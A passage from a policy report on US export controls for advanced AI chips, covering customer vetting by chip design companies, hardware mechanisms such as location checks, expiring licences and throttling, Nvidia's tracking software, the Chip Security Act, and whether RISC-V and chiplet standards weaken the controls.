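Custom design means more companies to check. TSMC may know Broadcom well but know nothing about a dozen companies that Broadcom designs for, and some of those may be buying for others. A rejected customer can also try another design company, and if each company keeps its refusals secret, the customer needs to deceive only one of them.

The business also concentrates many projects in a few companies that the United States or its allies can regulate. Broadcom and Marvell are American, and MediaTek, Alchip and Global Unichip are Taiwanese. These companies work with the customer long before the foundry receives an order. A company that has done the layout itself is also much harder to deceive about the chip's performance.

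For large AI chips, it makes sense to put more responsibility on the design companies, but the January 2025 rule does so only weakly. If Alchip counts as an authorized designer, a foundry's quarterly report to BIS could list Alchip and its product without naming the company that commissioned the chip. The accompanying vetting form covers other parties to the transaction, but a foundry may not know that one exists. The rule does not require these reports at all for approved designers such as Broadcom.

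BIS could require every approved or authorized chip design company to report who commissioned each advanced chip, who owns that customer and how many chips the customer received. It already considers an applicant's relationships with American and foreign companies when it decides on approved status, and it can suspend or revoke that status later. It has also said that it may impose reporting requirements on approved designers that raise security concerns.

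A reporting requirement would be more credible than a threat to revoke Broadcom's status. BIS would probably hesitate to revoke it, because that could delay Google's TPUs along with the suspicious order. BIS has more freedom with companies such as Alchip and Global Unichip, which were not on the original list of approved designers. If they apply for approval, BIS can examine their customers before deciding.

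A duty on approved companies would not apply to VeriSilicon or Brite in the same way, because they are Chinese and cannot become approved or authorized. If a foundry treats either company as the designer, the foundry needs a licence for any chip the presumption covers. The risk is that one of them does the design work and another company places the order in its own name. Foundries should ask who did the logic design and layout as well as who is paying.

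Design companies also have a conflict of interest, because they earn money from the customers they would be investigating. A company that asks difficult questions may lose a project to a rival that does not. All design companies should therefore face the same minimum requirements, and BIS should learn about refused orders as well as completed ones.

### Checks a design company could run

A design company could carry out most of these checks with information it already needs for the project:

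1. Before starting work, it identifies the customer's owners and ultimate parent, the source of the money and the data centres that will use the chips. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Authorized Integrated Circuit Designer Know Your Customer (KYC) Vetting Form* is a useful model, although foundries fill it in about designers. A design company would have to ask the same questions about its own customer.
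2. After the layout, it calculates TPP and performance density at the highest clock speed the chip can sustain. It also looks for connections to high-bandwidth memory or to a second die. These would be visible in the layout even if the customer planned to have the dies packaged elsewhere.
3. It compares the design with earlier work for restricted companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security already advises foundries to consider screening new design files against those they received from companies on the Entity List. A design company can also compare the logic code, but it cannot recognise a Huawei design if it has never seen one, so it still needs the foundry's comparison.
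4. During production, it compares the number of wafers with the number of working dies, packaged chips and deliveries. If 1,000 wafers hold 75 dies each and 60 per cent of the dies work, the customer should receive about 45,000 chips. If only 30,000 reach the agreed data centres, the company should find the other 15,000 before it orders more wafers.
5. After delivery, it asks for evidence that the chips are still where the customer said they would be, and makes later orders conditional on the answer.

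The prototype stage is a good time for the first full check of the customer. Designers often share the cost of a test wafer that carries several companies' designs. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents American chipmakers, asked BIS to exempt these wafers from the presumption because a batch usually contains only a few hundred dies of each design. As a fallback, it proposed a limit of 600 bare dies or ten wafers per production run for each end user. Six hundred dies would add very little compute, but a successful prototype often leads to a large order, and the customer could also take what it had learned to a foundry in China. BIS could exempt small batches from licensing and still require the design company to name the end user, which would be necessary anyway to apply the association's limit for each end user.

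The packaging check also depends on the design company. As the Semiconductor Industry Association points out, an approved packaging company must attest to the transistor count before the foundry ships it the wafers, so it can only describe the planned package. In a custom project, that plan will often come from the design company. The packaging company should confirm the number of dies again after assembling the first chips, and tell the foundry if the plan has changed.

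The clearest sign of failure would be finding a design company's circuit blocks in a teardown of a restricted company's chip. Some warning signs could appear earlier. A customer may have a nearly finished design but be unable to answer questions about its software, which suggests that someone else designed the chip. It may insist on bare dies when the design company normally delivers packaged chips, or order far more chips than its data centres can power. A change in the customer's ownership between the prototype and the main order should lead to a new check.

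Other signs are visible only to a foundry or BIS. The same large block of logic may turn up in orders from two design companies whose customers claim to be unrelated. A customer that one design company refused may reappear a few months later with another. If a design company with many new customers reports no refusals and no unresolved questions, BIS should be suspicious and inspect a sample of its files.

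## Building checks into the chips

Foundries and design companies can question a customer before they deliver its chips, but afterwards they depend largely on what the customer tells them. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in a chip or its firmware (the software built into a device) that reports on, verifies or limits the chip's use. It could keep working after the chip has changed owners several times.

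In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 existing or proposed mechanisms on a four-step scale from currently deployable to speculative. Ansari did not build or test anything, so the ratings rest on other researchers' published work. The mechanisms ready today are mostly administrative, such as export limits, inspections and cloud billing records, while those inside the chip are less mature.

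Most mechanisms inside the chip rely on digital signatures, which use a pair of keys. Only the holder of the private key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Whoever gets hold of the private key can therefore fake a report or issue a valid order.

| Mechanism | What the chip needs | Who holds the private key | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check by signal delay | A protected area that can sign messages | The chip, with a certificate from its vendor | Near-term in software, needs research as tamper-resistant hardware |
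| Signed report of identity | The same, plus a check on firmware at start-up | The chip, with a certificate from its vendor | Near-term |
| Signed report of workload | A protected area that covers every chip in the job | The chips, with certificates from their vendor | Needs research |
| Expiring licence | A circuit that checks licences and can stop the chip | The licence issuer, such as a regulator or several governments | Needs research |
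| Limit on linking chips | Links that run at full speed only between approved chips | Whoever approves the group of chips | Speculative |
| Throttling | Adjustable limits on speed or memory | Whoever may order the chip to slow down | Needs research |

### Timing a signal to locate a chip

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message:

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
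2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back. A recording of an earlier answer would be useless, because the number is new each time.
3. The server checks the signature and notes how much time has passed.

Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre per millisecond. The signal has to travel both ways, so:

greatest possible distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

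A chip that answers after 10 milliseconds is therefore at most about 1,000 kilometres from the landmark. If the landmark is in Singapore, the chip cannot be on Hainan, the nearest large part of China, which is almost 2,000 kilometres away. A smuggler could use radio links, since signals travel faster through air, at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, but even then the limit would be 1,500 kilometres.

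An operator can delay the answer but cannot speed it up, so a fast answer is strong evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow answer could come from a chip in China or from one in Malaysia on a congested line. The checker should repeat the measurement, keep the shortest time and use several landmarks to narrow down the area. The method works badly near borders. A landmark in Hanoi, roughly 150 kilometres from China, would have to receive an answer within 1.5 milliseconds to rule out a chip in China, and the chip might take that long just to sign the number.

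Ansari cites an estimate by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne that several dozen landmarks would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The H100 already has a protected area that could sign the answers.

If someone copies the private key out of a chip, a computer in Malaysia can answer for a chip in Shenzhen. The copying would show if the same key answered from two distant places at once, or if investigators found a chip in China that had supposedly been answering from Malaysia. Keeping the chip offline is an easier way to avoid the check. A government therefore needs a rule for chips that stop answering, such as banning further sales to the customer. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre, found in September 2026 that this type of check was the most effective and economical, according to ynet's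 *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?*. The check reveals smuggling only after the fact, however, and cannot switch a chip off.

### What a signed report proves

The H100 can also sign a report of its identity and configuration for another computer to check, a procedure called remote attestation. Nvidia fuses keys into each GPU during manufacture, and the GPU checks the signature on its firmware when it starts, before it signs a report. Cloud companies already use these reports to assure customers that nobody has tampered with a rented machine.

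A valid report shows that a genuine chip with unaltered firmware produced it, but not what the chip is computing, which a government would need to know to enforce a limit on training runs. The protected area would have to cover the whole job to show this, and a large training run uses thousands of chips at once. The 2025 research that Ansari relies on found that Nvidia's system did not yet protect jobs spread over several GPUs, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would.

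The H100 also has counters that record how many operations it performs and how much data it exchanges with other chips. Nvidia designed them for debugging, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest form of metering against a dishonest operator. The total number of operations would also need interpretation, because a thousand small jobs can add up to as many as one large training run.

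Yonadav Shavit has proposed a way to tell the two apart. The chip's firmware would save fingerprints of the model's weights from time to time during training. Inspectors would later select some chips and check whether the developer's declared training run could have produced those fingerprints. This would require repeating parts of the run on computers both sides trusted. Shavit leaves it to future research to make the procedure both efficient and provably secure.

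Signals from outside the chip may be enough when the operator cooperates. In one test that Ansari cites, software recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from power use, network traffic and processor activity. Nobody has systematically tested such software against an operator who disguises the work.

Signed reports are only as reliable as the protection around the signing keys. Researchers have repeatedly broken into similar protected areas in Intel's processors, for example by disturbing the voltage. An attacker who extracts one chip's key can forge that chip's reports, while stealing the key the vendor uses to certify its chips would let an attacker forge reports from any number of chips that do not exist.

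### Licences that expire

A chip with an expiring licence stops or slows down unless someone renews its permission to run. In the most detailed design, by James Petrie, the manufacturer spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block works as follows:

1. It generates a random number and sends it to the licence issuer.
2. The issuer signs the number as part of a licence for a certain amount of computation.
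3. The block checks the signature with the issuer's public key, which the manufacturer has wired permanently into the chip.
4. The block counts down as the chip works. At zero, it halts the circuit it controls, and the chip fails.

Each block needs up to 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use up to 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari thinks the blocks would need more transistors to resist attackers who measure the chip's power use or disturb its voltage. Petrie's scheme exists only as a design. RAND has described a variant in which a chip without a valid licence slows to 1 per cent of its normal speed. Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock, which is similar in principle.

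Unlike a location check, a licence works on a chip that never goes online, because the chip stops when its allowance runs out. But front companies have ordered chips for others and could apply for renewals too, so the issuer would still need location reports or inspections to decide whom to trust.

The private key is also far more dangerous here than in a location check. A thief could use it to license every smuggled chip, and the issuer could not replace the public key in chips already sold. If the issuer lost the private key or refused to sign, every chip that depended on it would eventually stop working.

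Onni Aarne and colleagues estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that enough of the chips would be in use four years after that. If the companies started at the end of 2026, the mechanisms would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

### Limits on linking chips

Large training runs need fast links between chips, so BIS once asked for comments on a proposal to restrict those links. Chips would exchange data at full speed only within an approved group, or pod, and each chip would be limited to less than 1 gigabyte per second outside it. Buyers could still run finished models within a pod but would find it hard to join many pods into a training cluster. The chips would need a way to recognise members of their own pod, and whoever approved the membership would control which chips could connect at full speed.

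New training methods are making this idea less likely to work. The distant computers that trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. At 16 bits per weight, a full copy of the model takes up 20 gigabytes. A link carrying 1 gigabyte per second could send that in 20 seconds, less than 1 per cent of the interval. A model with a trillion weights would need 33 minutes over one such link, but the chips in a pod could shorten this by each sending a part of it. It is unclear whether these methods can produce frontier models. Ansari found no published analysis of which speed limit would stop frontier training without also harming scientific computing.

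### Slowing a chip down

Throttling leaves a chip running at reduced speed. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, tested ways to throttle a GPU by limiting its memory system. They ran the main calculations of three language models on a detailed simulator of Nvidia's A100, but did not make a chip.

A language model first processes the whole prompt and then generates its answer piece by piece. When Ma and Forzani cut the capacity of the L2 cache, a store of fast memory that the whole chip shares, to an eighth, prompt processing slowed by up to 80 per cent but generation hardly changed. Making the cache eight times slower to respond instead slowed generation by 80 per cent, with little effect on prompt processing. A control meant to slow both stages would have to combine the two changes. It would add little circuitry, fewer than about 10,000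 one-bit storage cells, and the chip settles at its new speed in less than a tenth of a millisecond.

The study concerns malicious users and AI systems that misbehave. It assumes that an attacker cannot alter the chip's circuits, and it leaves open who may order a chip to slow down. For export control, cutting a chip's speed by 80 per cent would be fairly weak, because a prohibited buyer could make up for it with five times as many chips. If a licence cut the speed to 1 per cent, the buyer would need a hundred times as many.

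### A guard processor in a sealed enclosure

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single device that could perform most of these functions. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold the AI chip, its memory and a second, general-purpose processor. All data going into or out of the AI chip would pass through this "guarantee processor", which could sign claims about the chip's work or enforce rules on it.

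The guarantee processor could combine information from many devices and confirm, for example, that a developer had trained a model with less than a certain amount of compute, without revealing the exact amount. It could also let a model run only on particular devices with its safeguards in place. The chip's owner could set the rules, or a group of states could set them jointly. The guarantee processor might require new firmware every three months and block the chip if the owner did not install it. If someone tried to open the enclosure, a separate circuit, which nobody could trigger remotely, would erase the keys and could also destroy the chip.

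This is also only a proposal. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure. Ansari notes that nobody has worked out how much the guarantee processor would slow the AI chip. The design has to be open to inspection and hard to tamper with, because rival states would both have to trust it.

The protection a chip needs depends on the attacker. Ansari expects ordinary companies to look for weaknesses in firmware, and well-funded groups to try to extract keys with commercially available equipment. A state could open chips in a specialised laboratory, but opening thousands would cost too much. That cost is a deterrent only if every chip has its own secrets. If opening one chip reveals a shared key or a flaw that software can exploit, the attacker doesn't need to open the rest.

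Ansari therefore suggests aiming for tamper evidence, as nuclear inspectors do, so that an attack leaves traces inspectors can find later. This would suit a treaty whose members admit inspectors, but it would do little against smuggling, because inspectors rarely get to see a smuggled chip.

### What a dominant vendor makes easier

As long as Nvidia supplies most new compute, a government has to persuade only one company to get a mechanism into most of it, and auditors have only a few designs to examine.

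Even so, old chips remain in use. Suppose that one vendor supplies 70 per cent of new compute and builds the mechanism into every chip it sells from now on. If the world's installed compute doubles each year and nobody retires old chips, the share covered after n years is:

coverage = 70 per cent × (1 − 1/2ⁿ)

If installed compute doubles each year, half of it is new after one year. The mechanism is in 70 per cent of that half, so coverage is 35 per cent. Coverage reaches about 61 per cent after three years and can never exceed 70 per cent unless other vendors adopt it. If installed compute grew by only 50 per cent a year, coverage after three years would be about 49 per cent.

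These figures weight all compute equally, but a prohibited buyer would look for older chips or chips from other vendors. The formula also excludes the years needed to develop a mechanism. A mechanism that works through a software update can start sooner and reach chips already sold, if their owners install the update.

The same concentration makes mistakes more damaging. After three years, one design flaw or stolen vendor key would affect 61 per cent of the world's compute. If the mechanism only reported location, the reports would become worthless, but the chips would keep running. If it relied on licences, a long failure at the issuer could stop most of the world's AI services. A government that wants to use Nvidia's market position should therefore start with mechanisms that cannot disable a chip.

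### Nvidia's tracking software

In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated software that could tell which country a chip was in (carried by Republic World as *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*). The software used the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers to locate the chip, and would be available first for Blackwell chips. The same month, Nvidia announced an optional service, now called Fleet Intelligence, to help data centres monitor their GPUs. Nvidia described the service as read-only and said that Nvidia GPUs had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors.

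Nvidia has since explained how the service works. The customer installs a program called an agent on each server, and the agent sends data on the chips' use, temperature and faults to Nvidia's cloud. It also collects signed measurements from each GPU. Nvidia compares these with the values it expects for the GPU's firmware and returns a pass or a fail, daily or on request. The agent's code is public, so customers can check what it sends.

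The signed checks work only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. The service can monitor older Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, but cannot use attestation to confirm that they are genuine. The technical description mentions grouping servers by location but does not explain how Nvidia would verify those locations.

The service was voluntary at first, so smugglers could decline to install it, as Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. In November 2026, Nvidia began to require it from companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official cloud partners, a status that brings preferred access to its chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which cited Bloomberg. At that point, Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer that used the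 software.

On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Its press release, quoted in Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, says the tool lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". Nvidia also promised to keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) notes that Nvidia had not said when the requirement would start, which chip generations it would cover or what would happen to companies that refused. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia had also not specified how it would verify locations for the audits.

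Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Even if each were as powerful as three H100s, together they would have only about a tenth of the computing power Nvidia shipped in the last quarter of 2025. The requirement should increase the number of GPUs covered, but it applies to neoclouds that Nvidia already knows, and smugglers will not enrol their data centres.

The software could still help catch diversion from an enrolled company. If a neocloud buys 5,000 GPUs and only 4,200 report, an official can ask to see the other 800. This works only if someone compares the reports with Nvidia's sales records by serial number. Officials would also need the neocloud's customer records to see who is renting the chips.

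### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make voluntary checks like these mandatory. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

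The committee's version of the Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The definition covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories" (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Commerce could choose signal-delay checks but would not have to. ZDNet Korea reports that this version does not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown, and that Commerce could waive some requirements if they threatened American competitiveness. Chip companies would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

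This flexibility lets Commerce start with methods that already exist, but it could also allow a weak rule. A rule that relied on the companies' own statements would add little to what BIS can already demand. Rehman argues for random or short-notice inspections because regular ones give operators time to move chips in or out. Commerce could set a higher standard by requiring signed location checks for chips that support them and surprise inspections for the rest.

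Industry disputes that tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said tracking was feasible. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Nvidia's earlier demonstrations support Foster's account for its newest chips. The association's doubts may still be fair for older products, smaller vendors and checks that have to withstand a determined attacker.

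ynet reports that Foster plans to go further in early 2027 with a bill that would require chips to have a valid licence to run. Such a law would depend on technology that companies have not yet developed.

### The dispute over backdoors

Nvidia has opposed controls inside its chips mainly on security grounds. In August 2025, Reber wrote for the company in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". A backdoor is a hidden way into a system. Reber points out that Nvidia's GPUs are also used in medical scanners and air-traffic systems, where a remote shutdown could endanger lives. PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025) reports that the company also cites the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s that gave the government a way to read users' messages. It adds Nvidia's argument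 that users can switch off optional software and install fixes, whereas a flaw in the hardware is permanent.

These arguments are strong against expiring licences, which deliberately give someone the power to stop a chip, but much weaker against location checks. A location check needs only a signed answer to a random number and gives the checker no control over the chip. Software experts told Reuters that Nvidia could verify location without making its products less secure. Nvidia's customers already trust the company to sign their firmware, so a thief with that signing key could do great harm even if no government required tracking. Nvidia's own software supports the case for location checks, because it reports on chips but cannot disable them. However, the software is no longer optional for every customer, which weakens the contrast Nvidia drew in 2025.

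The companies worry that foreign customers will avoid chips that report to the United States. Three firms that develop location technology argued in a June 2026 letter to Congress that reliable checks would increase sales and speed up export approvals, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), an article by the Russian state outlet 俄罗斯卫星通讯社 that cited NBC. The firms acknowledged that they would benefit. Their argument is plausible for buyers in countries where BIS now requires a licence, if BIS approves verified sales faster. Buyers who need no licence would get only the extra burden, though most have few other sources of comparable chips.

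Privacy depends on how much the reports contain. Detailed records of power use and network traffic could reveal when a company is training a new model, which its competitors would like to know. Petrie and colleagues propose that the guarantee processor release only a general conclusion, but Ansari warns that stronger privacy usually means weaker verification. A location check can avoid most of this problem because it needs no information about the chip's work. A government could therefore require the location part of a service like Fleet Intelligence and leave the performance data optional.

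Foreign governments worry more about who controls the chips. On 31 July 2025 China's Cyberspace Administration asked Nvidia whether the H20 chips it sold in China could report their location or be shut down remotely, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible 'Security Risks' of Exported H20 Chips* (2025). The agency pointed to American lawmakers' calls for such functions. Nvidia denied that its chips had them, and published Reber's post in English and Chinese the following week, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports. There is no public evidence that the H20 contained a hidden shutdown function, but the proposals alone gave Beijing a reason to question the chip.

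Open designs could answer part of this concern by letting other countries inspect the mechanism, but they would not settle who may use it. Petrie and colleagues suggest that certain actions could require approval from several governments, so that the United States could not act alone. Nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail, and a country that depends on imported chips might reject it even if someone did. Nuclear inspectors, by comparison, work in countries that have agreed to admit them, and they cannot switch off a reactor from abroad.

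## Open instruction sets and chiplet standards

If chip designs were public, rival governments could inspect the control functions inside them. Public designs could also help the companies that the United States is trying to keep from making AI chips. American lawmakers have raised this concern mainly about RISC-V, a free instruction set. An instruction set is the list of basic commands a processor understands, such as adding two numbers.

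### What RISC-V makes free

Krste Asanović and his students at the University of California, Berkeley, started RISC-V in 2010 for their own use, as Feng (2026), in *Amid U.S.–China chip rivalry, open-standard designers warn their vision is at risk*, reports. Anyone may build a processor that understands its commands without paying a royalty, whereas Arm charges for the use of its instruction set. But a working AI chip needs much more than a list of commands:

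| Layer | What it is | Does RISC-V make it free? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction set | The list of commands | Yes |
| Processor design, or core | The circuit that carries out the commands | Only if its designer chooses to publish it |
| AI arithmetic units | The circuits that multiply large tables of numbers | No |
| Software | Compilers, operating systems and AI libraries | Partly: basic tools are free, but someone must adapt the AI libraries to each chip |
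| Manufactured chip | Processed silicon with memory, in a package | No: it still takes design tools, a foundry and memory makers |

Nvidia and AMD generally use their own instruction sets for AI chips, according to CSET, an American research centre. Companies more often license an instruction set from Arm or Intel for general-purpose processors (CPUs), which run the operating system and assign work to the accelerators. In September 2026 AMD and SiFive, an American designer of RISC-V cores, demonstrated a server that combined RISC-V CPUs with AMD's graphics cards and software. Libnanews' *RISC-V* points out that the graphics cards did the AI calculations. RISC-V replaced only the instruction set of the CPUs, which supply very little of the server's AI compute.

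### XuanTie and Tenstorrent

Alibaba's XuanTie cores are among the best-known Chinese RISC-V designs. The C910, introduced in 2019, ran at up to 2.5 gigahertz on TSMC's 12-nanometre process, and Alibaba's engineers rated it about level with an Arm phone core from 2016. Alibaba published the C910's code in 2021, so the core is free, as is the RISC-V instruction set. Alibaba says the C930, a server core from 2025, scores 15 points per gigahertz on SPECint2006, a standard test of general computing. It licenses the C930 design to other companies, so the core's final speed depends on the manufacturing process the licensee chooses.

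Neither core is an AI accelerator. Sophgo, whose dies ended up in Huawei's chips, also sells a server processor with 64 XuanTie cores running at 2 gigahertz. Even if each core completed sixteen 16-bit multiply-accumulate operations per clock cycle, the processor would have a TPP of about 66, compared with about 240 times that for an H100.

Tenstorrent, an American company led by the chip designer Jim Keller, makes AI accelerators. In its Blackhole chip, small RISC-V processors direct the flow of data while Tenstorrent's own circuits do the AI arithmetic. TSMC makes the chip on its 6-nanometre process. In 2024 Tenstorrent announced a speed of 745 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 745 × 8, or 5,960. That is more than a third of the H100's TPP and above the 4,800 limit, so a chip with these specifications needs a licence for China whatever its instruction set.

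Blackhole has 32 gigabytes of ordinary graphics memory instead of high-bandwidth memory. Tenstorrent therefore doesn't have to compete for the scarcest component, but the memory delivers only about a seventh as much data per second as the H100's. An official who counted AI chips by their high-bandwidth memory would miss Blackhole.

Tenstorrent (2026) announced in October 2026 that it had raised $1.5 billion at a valuation of $6.2 billion. ServerNews' *Tenstorrent завершила раунд финансирования на $1,5 млрд с оценкой $6,2 млрд* reports that the valuation had more than doubled since 2024, and that Tenstorrent had discussed a takeover with Intel and Qualcomm earlier in the year but chose to raise money instead. Tenstorrent claims "industry-leading latency and throughput" in its press release but gives no figures, so the investment is better evidence of investors' confidence than of the chip's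 performance.

Tenstorrent also licenses its CPU and AI cores to other chip designers, including Samsung and LG. These licenses cover the AI arithmetic units, which RISC-V does not supply. Because Tenstorrent licenses these designs privately, the US government can restrict who receives them, which it cannot easily do with the RISC-V instruction set.

### Why published standards fall outside the rules

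US export law covers technology and software as well as goods, but it exempts most information already public. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, technology counts as "published" if the public can obtain it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example from an open website. Certain encryption software and files for making guns are exceptions. RISC-V's specifications meet this test because anyone may download and copy them, so Chinese engineers can read them and American companies can use them without a licence.

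The exemption covers only published information. Performance limits still apply to a chip built from a published design. An American engineer who used unpublished knowledge to help a Chinese company turn a public core into a chip could also need a licence.

A narrower exemption covers unpublished information that companies exchange while they work on a standard. The standard must be public or intended for publication, and BIS must control the information only lightly or not at all, with exceptions for some encryption and spacecraft technology. Unpublished designs for AI chips above the performance limits do not qualify.

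After BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, American companies stopped sharing information in some standards bodies for fear of breaking the rules, and those bodies became reluctant to meet in the United States. BIS widened the standards exemption in response. In its July 2024 rule, it concluded that the danger of losing American influence over standards "far outweighs" the risk of releasing low-level technology to listed companies (BIS, 2024).

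One commenter told BIS that nearly all standards carry copyright notices, which might prevent them from counting as "published". BIS answered that the standards exemption made it unnecessary to change the definition. However, that exemption requires a published standard. This hardly affects RISC-V, which has a permissive copyright licence, but companies working on standards with stricter terms may want BIS to clarify whether those standards count as published.

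### The campaign to restrict RISC-V

In October 2023, Senator Marco Rubio accused China in a Reuters report carried by Dawn of using open chip designs "to dodge our sanctions". Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, feared that export law could not deal with open-source technology. On 1 November, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2023) published a letter in which lawmakers called for urgent action to keep American know-how out of China's RISC-V work. Nellis reports in *US lawmakers press Biden for plans on Chinese use of open chip* that the lawmakers also asked how the government might require American companies to get a licence before working with Chinese companies on RISC-V.

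The Commerce Department replied in April 2024 that it was reviewing the risks, according to Tom's Hardware's *US investigates China's access to RISC-V*. It does not appear to have published a result. Both exemptions were still in the regulations in August 2026, and BIS announced no change to either in its summary of the November 2026 rule. The campaign has continued. In 2026 a retired colonel named McAllister reportedly urged Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, to bring RISC-V under export controls. *中國AI晶片自主研發面臨新挑戰！美國擬封殺RISC-V、開源晶片架構恐納出口管制*, from the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網, bases this on unconfirmed information, and it describes a private citizen's appeal rather than a bill.

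Even a government determined to restrict RISC-V would have few ways to do so. RISC-V International, which manages the standard, moved its legal seat from the United States to Switzerland in March 2020. Asanović says the move was meant to show neutrality between the United States and China, whereas the organisation officially said it did not reflect any one country's actions. CSET argues that BIS cannot stop a Swiss body from publishing standards or admitting Chinese members. Its only clear option is to restrict Americans' participation.

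That would probably hurt the United States more than China. Chinese representatives hold five places among the organisation's top-level members, according to 鉅亨網, and could carry on without the Americans. CSET also thinks American start-ups might move abroad and larger companies might return to less suitable proprietary instruction sets. It recommends supporting American work on RISC-V instead.

China's government has encouraged RISC-V for some years. The state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences develops an open core called XiangShan. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported in March 2025 that eight government bodies were drafting guidance to promote RISC-V nationwide, but it is unclear whether they issued it. But Wu Wei, who runs a RISC-V group in Beijing, told Feng that many Chinese RISC-V companies are immature and disappear when their funding runs out.

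### How chiplets lower the cost of entry

Chiplets are small dies designed to be joined with others in one package. They waste less silicon, because a defect ruins only the small die it falls on. A simple estimate of the share of dies that work is:

yield = e^(−die area × defects per unit of area)

With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 45 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies work, compared with 82 per cent of 200-square-millimetre dies. A manufacturer would need about 1,780 square millimetres of silicon for each working large die, but about 980 for four working small dies. The comparison assumes the manufacturer can test the small dies before joining them and loses none in packaging.

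Chiplets could also save design work. A start-up could design only the die that does the AI arithmetic and buy the dies that handle memory and networking from other companies. LaPedus says in *Chiplet Consortium Releases New Spec* that most companies lack the resources for chiplets, but that open standards should allow more of them to use the approach. The main standard is Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express (UCIe), managed by an industry group formed in March 2022. The group had more than 140 members by August 2025, according to UCIe Consortium (2025), and its board includes Alibaba as well as Intel, Nvidia and TSMC.

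UCIe lets dies from different suppliers exchange data by specifying:

1. The physical connection. The designers of both dies put their metal contacts in compatible positions and use the same electrical signals.
2. The checking of data. A circuit on each die detects errors and asks for damaged data again.
3. The format of the data. Designers can use formats that already connect parts inside servers, so they need less new software.

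A packaging company then mounts the dies side by side and tests the result. Under UCIe 3.0, released in August 2025, each wire can carry up to 64 billion bits a second, twice the previous maximum, according to the UCIe Consortium. Advanced packages use blocks of 64 wires in each direction, so a block can carry about 512 gigabytes a second each way. Ordinary packages use blocks of 16 wires, which carry a quarter as much, but they do not need scarce packaging services such as TSMC's CoWoS.

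Companies that use a common connection between dies still have to agree on power, cooling and testing, and on who pays if one supplier's die ruins a package containing other suppliers' dies. Nvidia and AMD use their own links to join the dies in their AI chips. A start-up cannot yet build a competitive accelerator from off-the-shelf dies.

Chinese groups have written separate standards. One group published a chiplet interface in December 2022. Another, linked to Tsinghua University, released an interface in 2023 for the packaging materials available in China. These standards would matter most if Chinese companies lost access to UCIe or to foreign packaging. In the meantime, a die that follows only a Chinese standard cannot easily connect to foreign dies.

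### When each die is legal but the package is not

The limits on TPP and performance density apply to all the dies in a package together, so cutting a large die into chiplets does not help if the finished package is what crosses the border. But someone could export the chiplets separately. Suppose a chiplet has a TPP of 1,000 and an area of 200 square millimetres:

| Chiplets in the package | TPP | Performance density | Category |
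|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 5.0 | Below the thresholds |
| 2 | 2,000 | 5.0 | 3A090.b |
| 4 | 4,000 | 5.0 | 3A090.b |
| 5 | 5,000 | 5.0 | 3A090.a |

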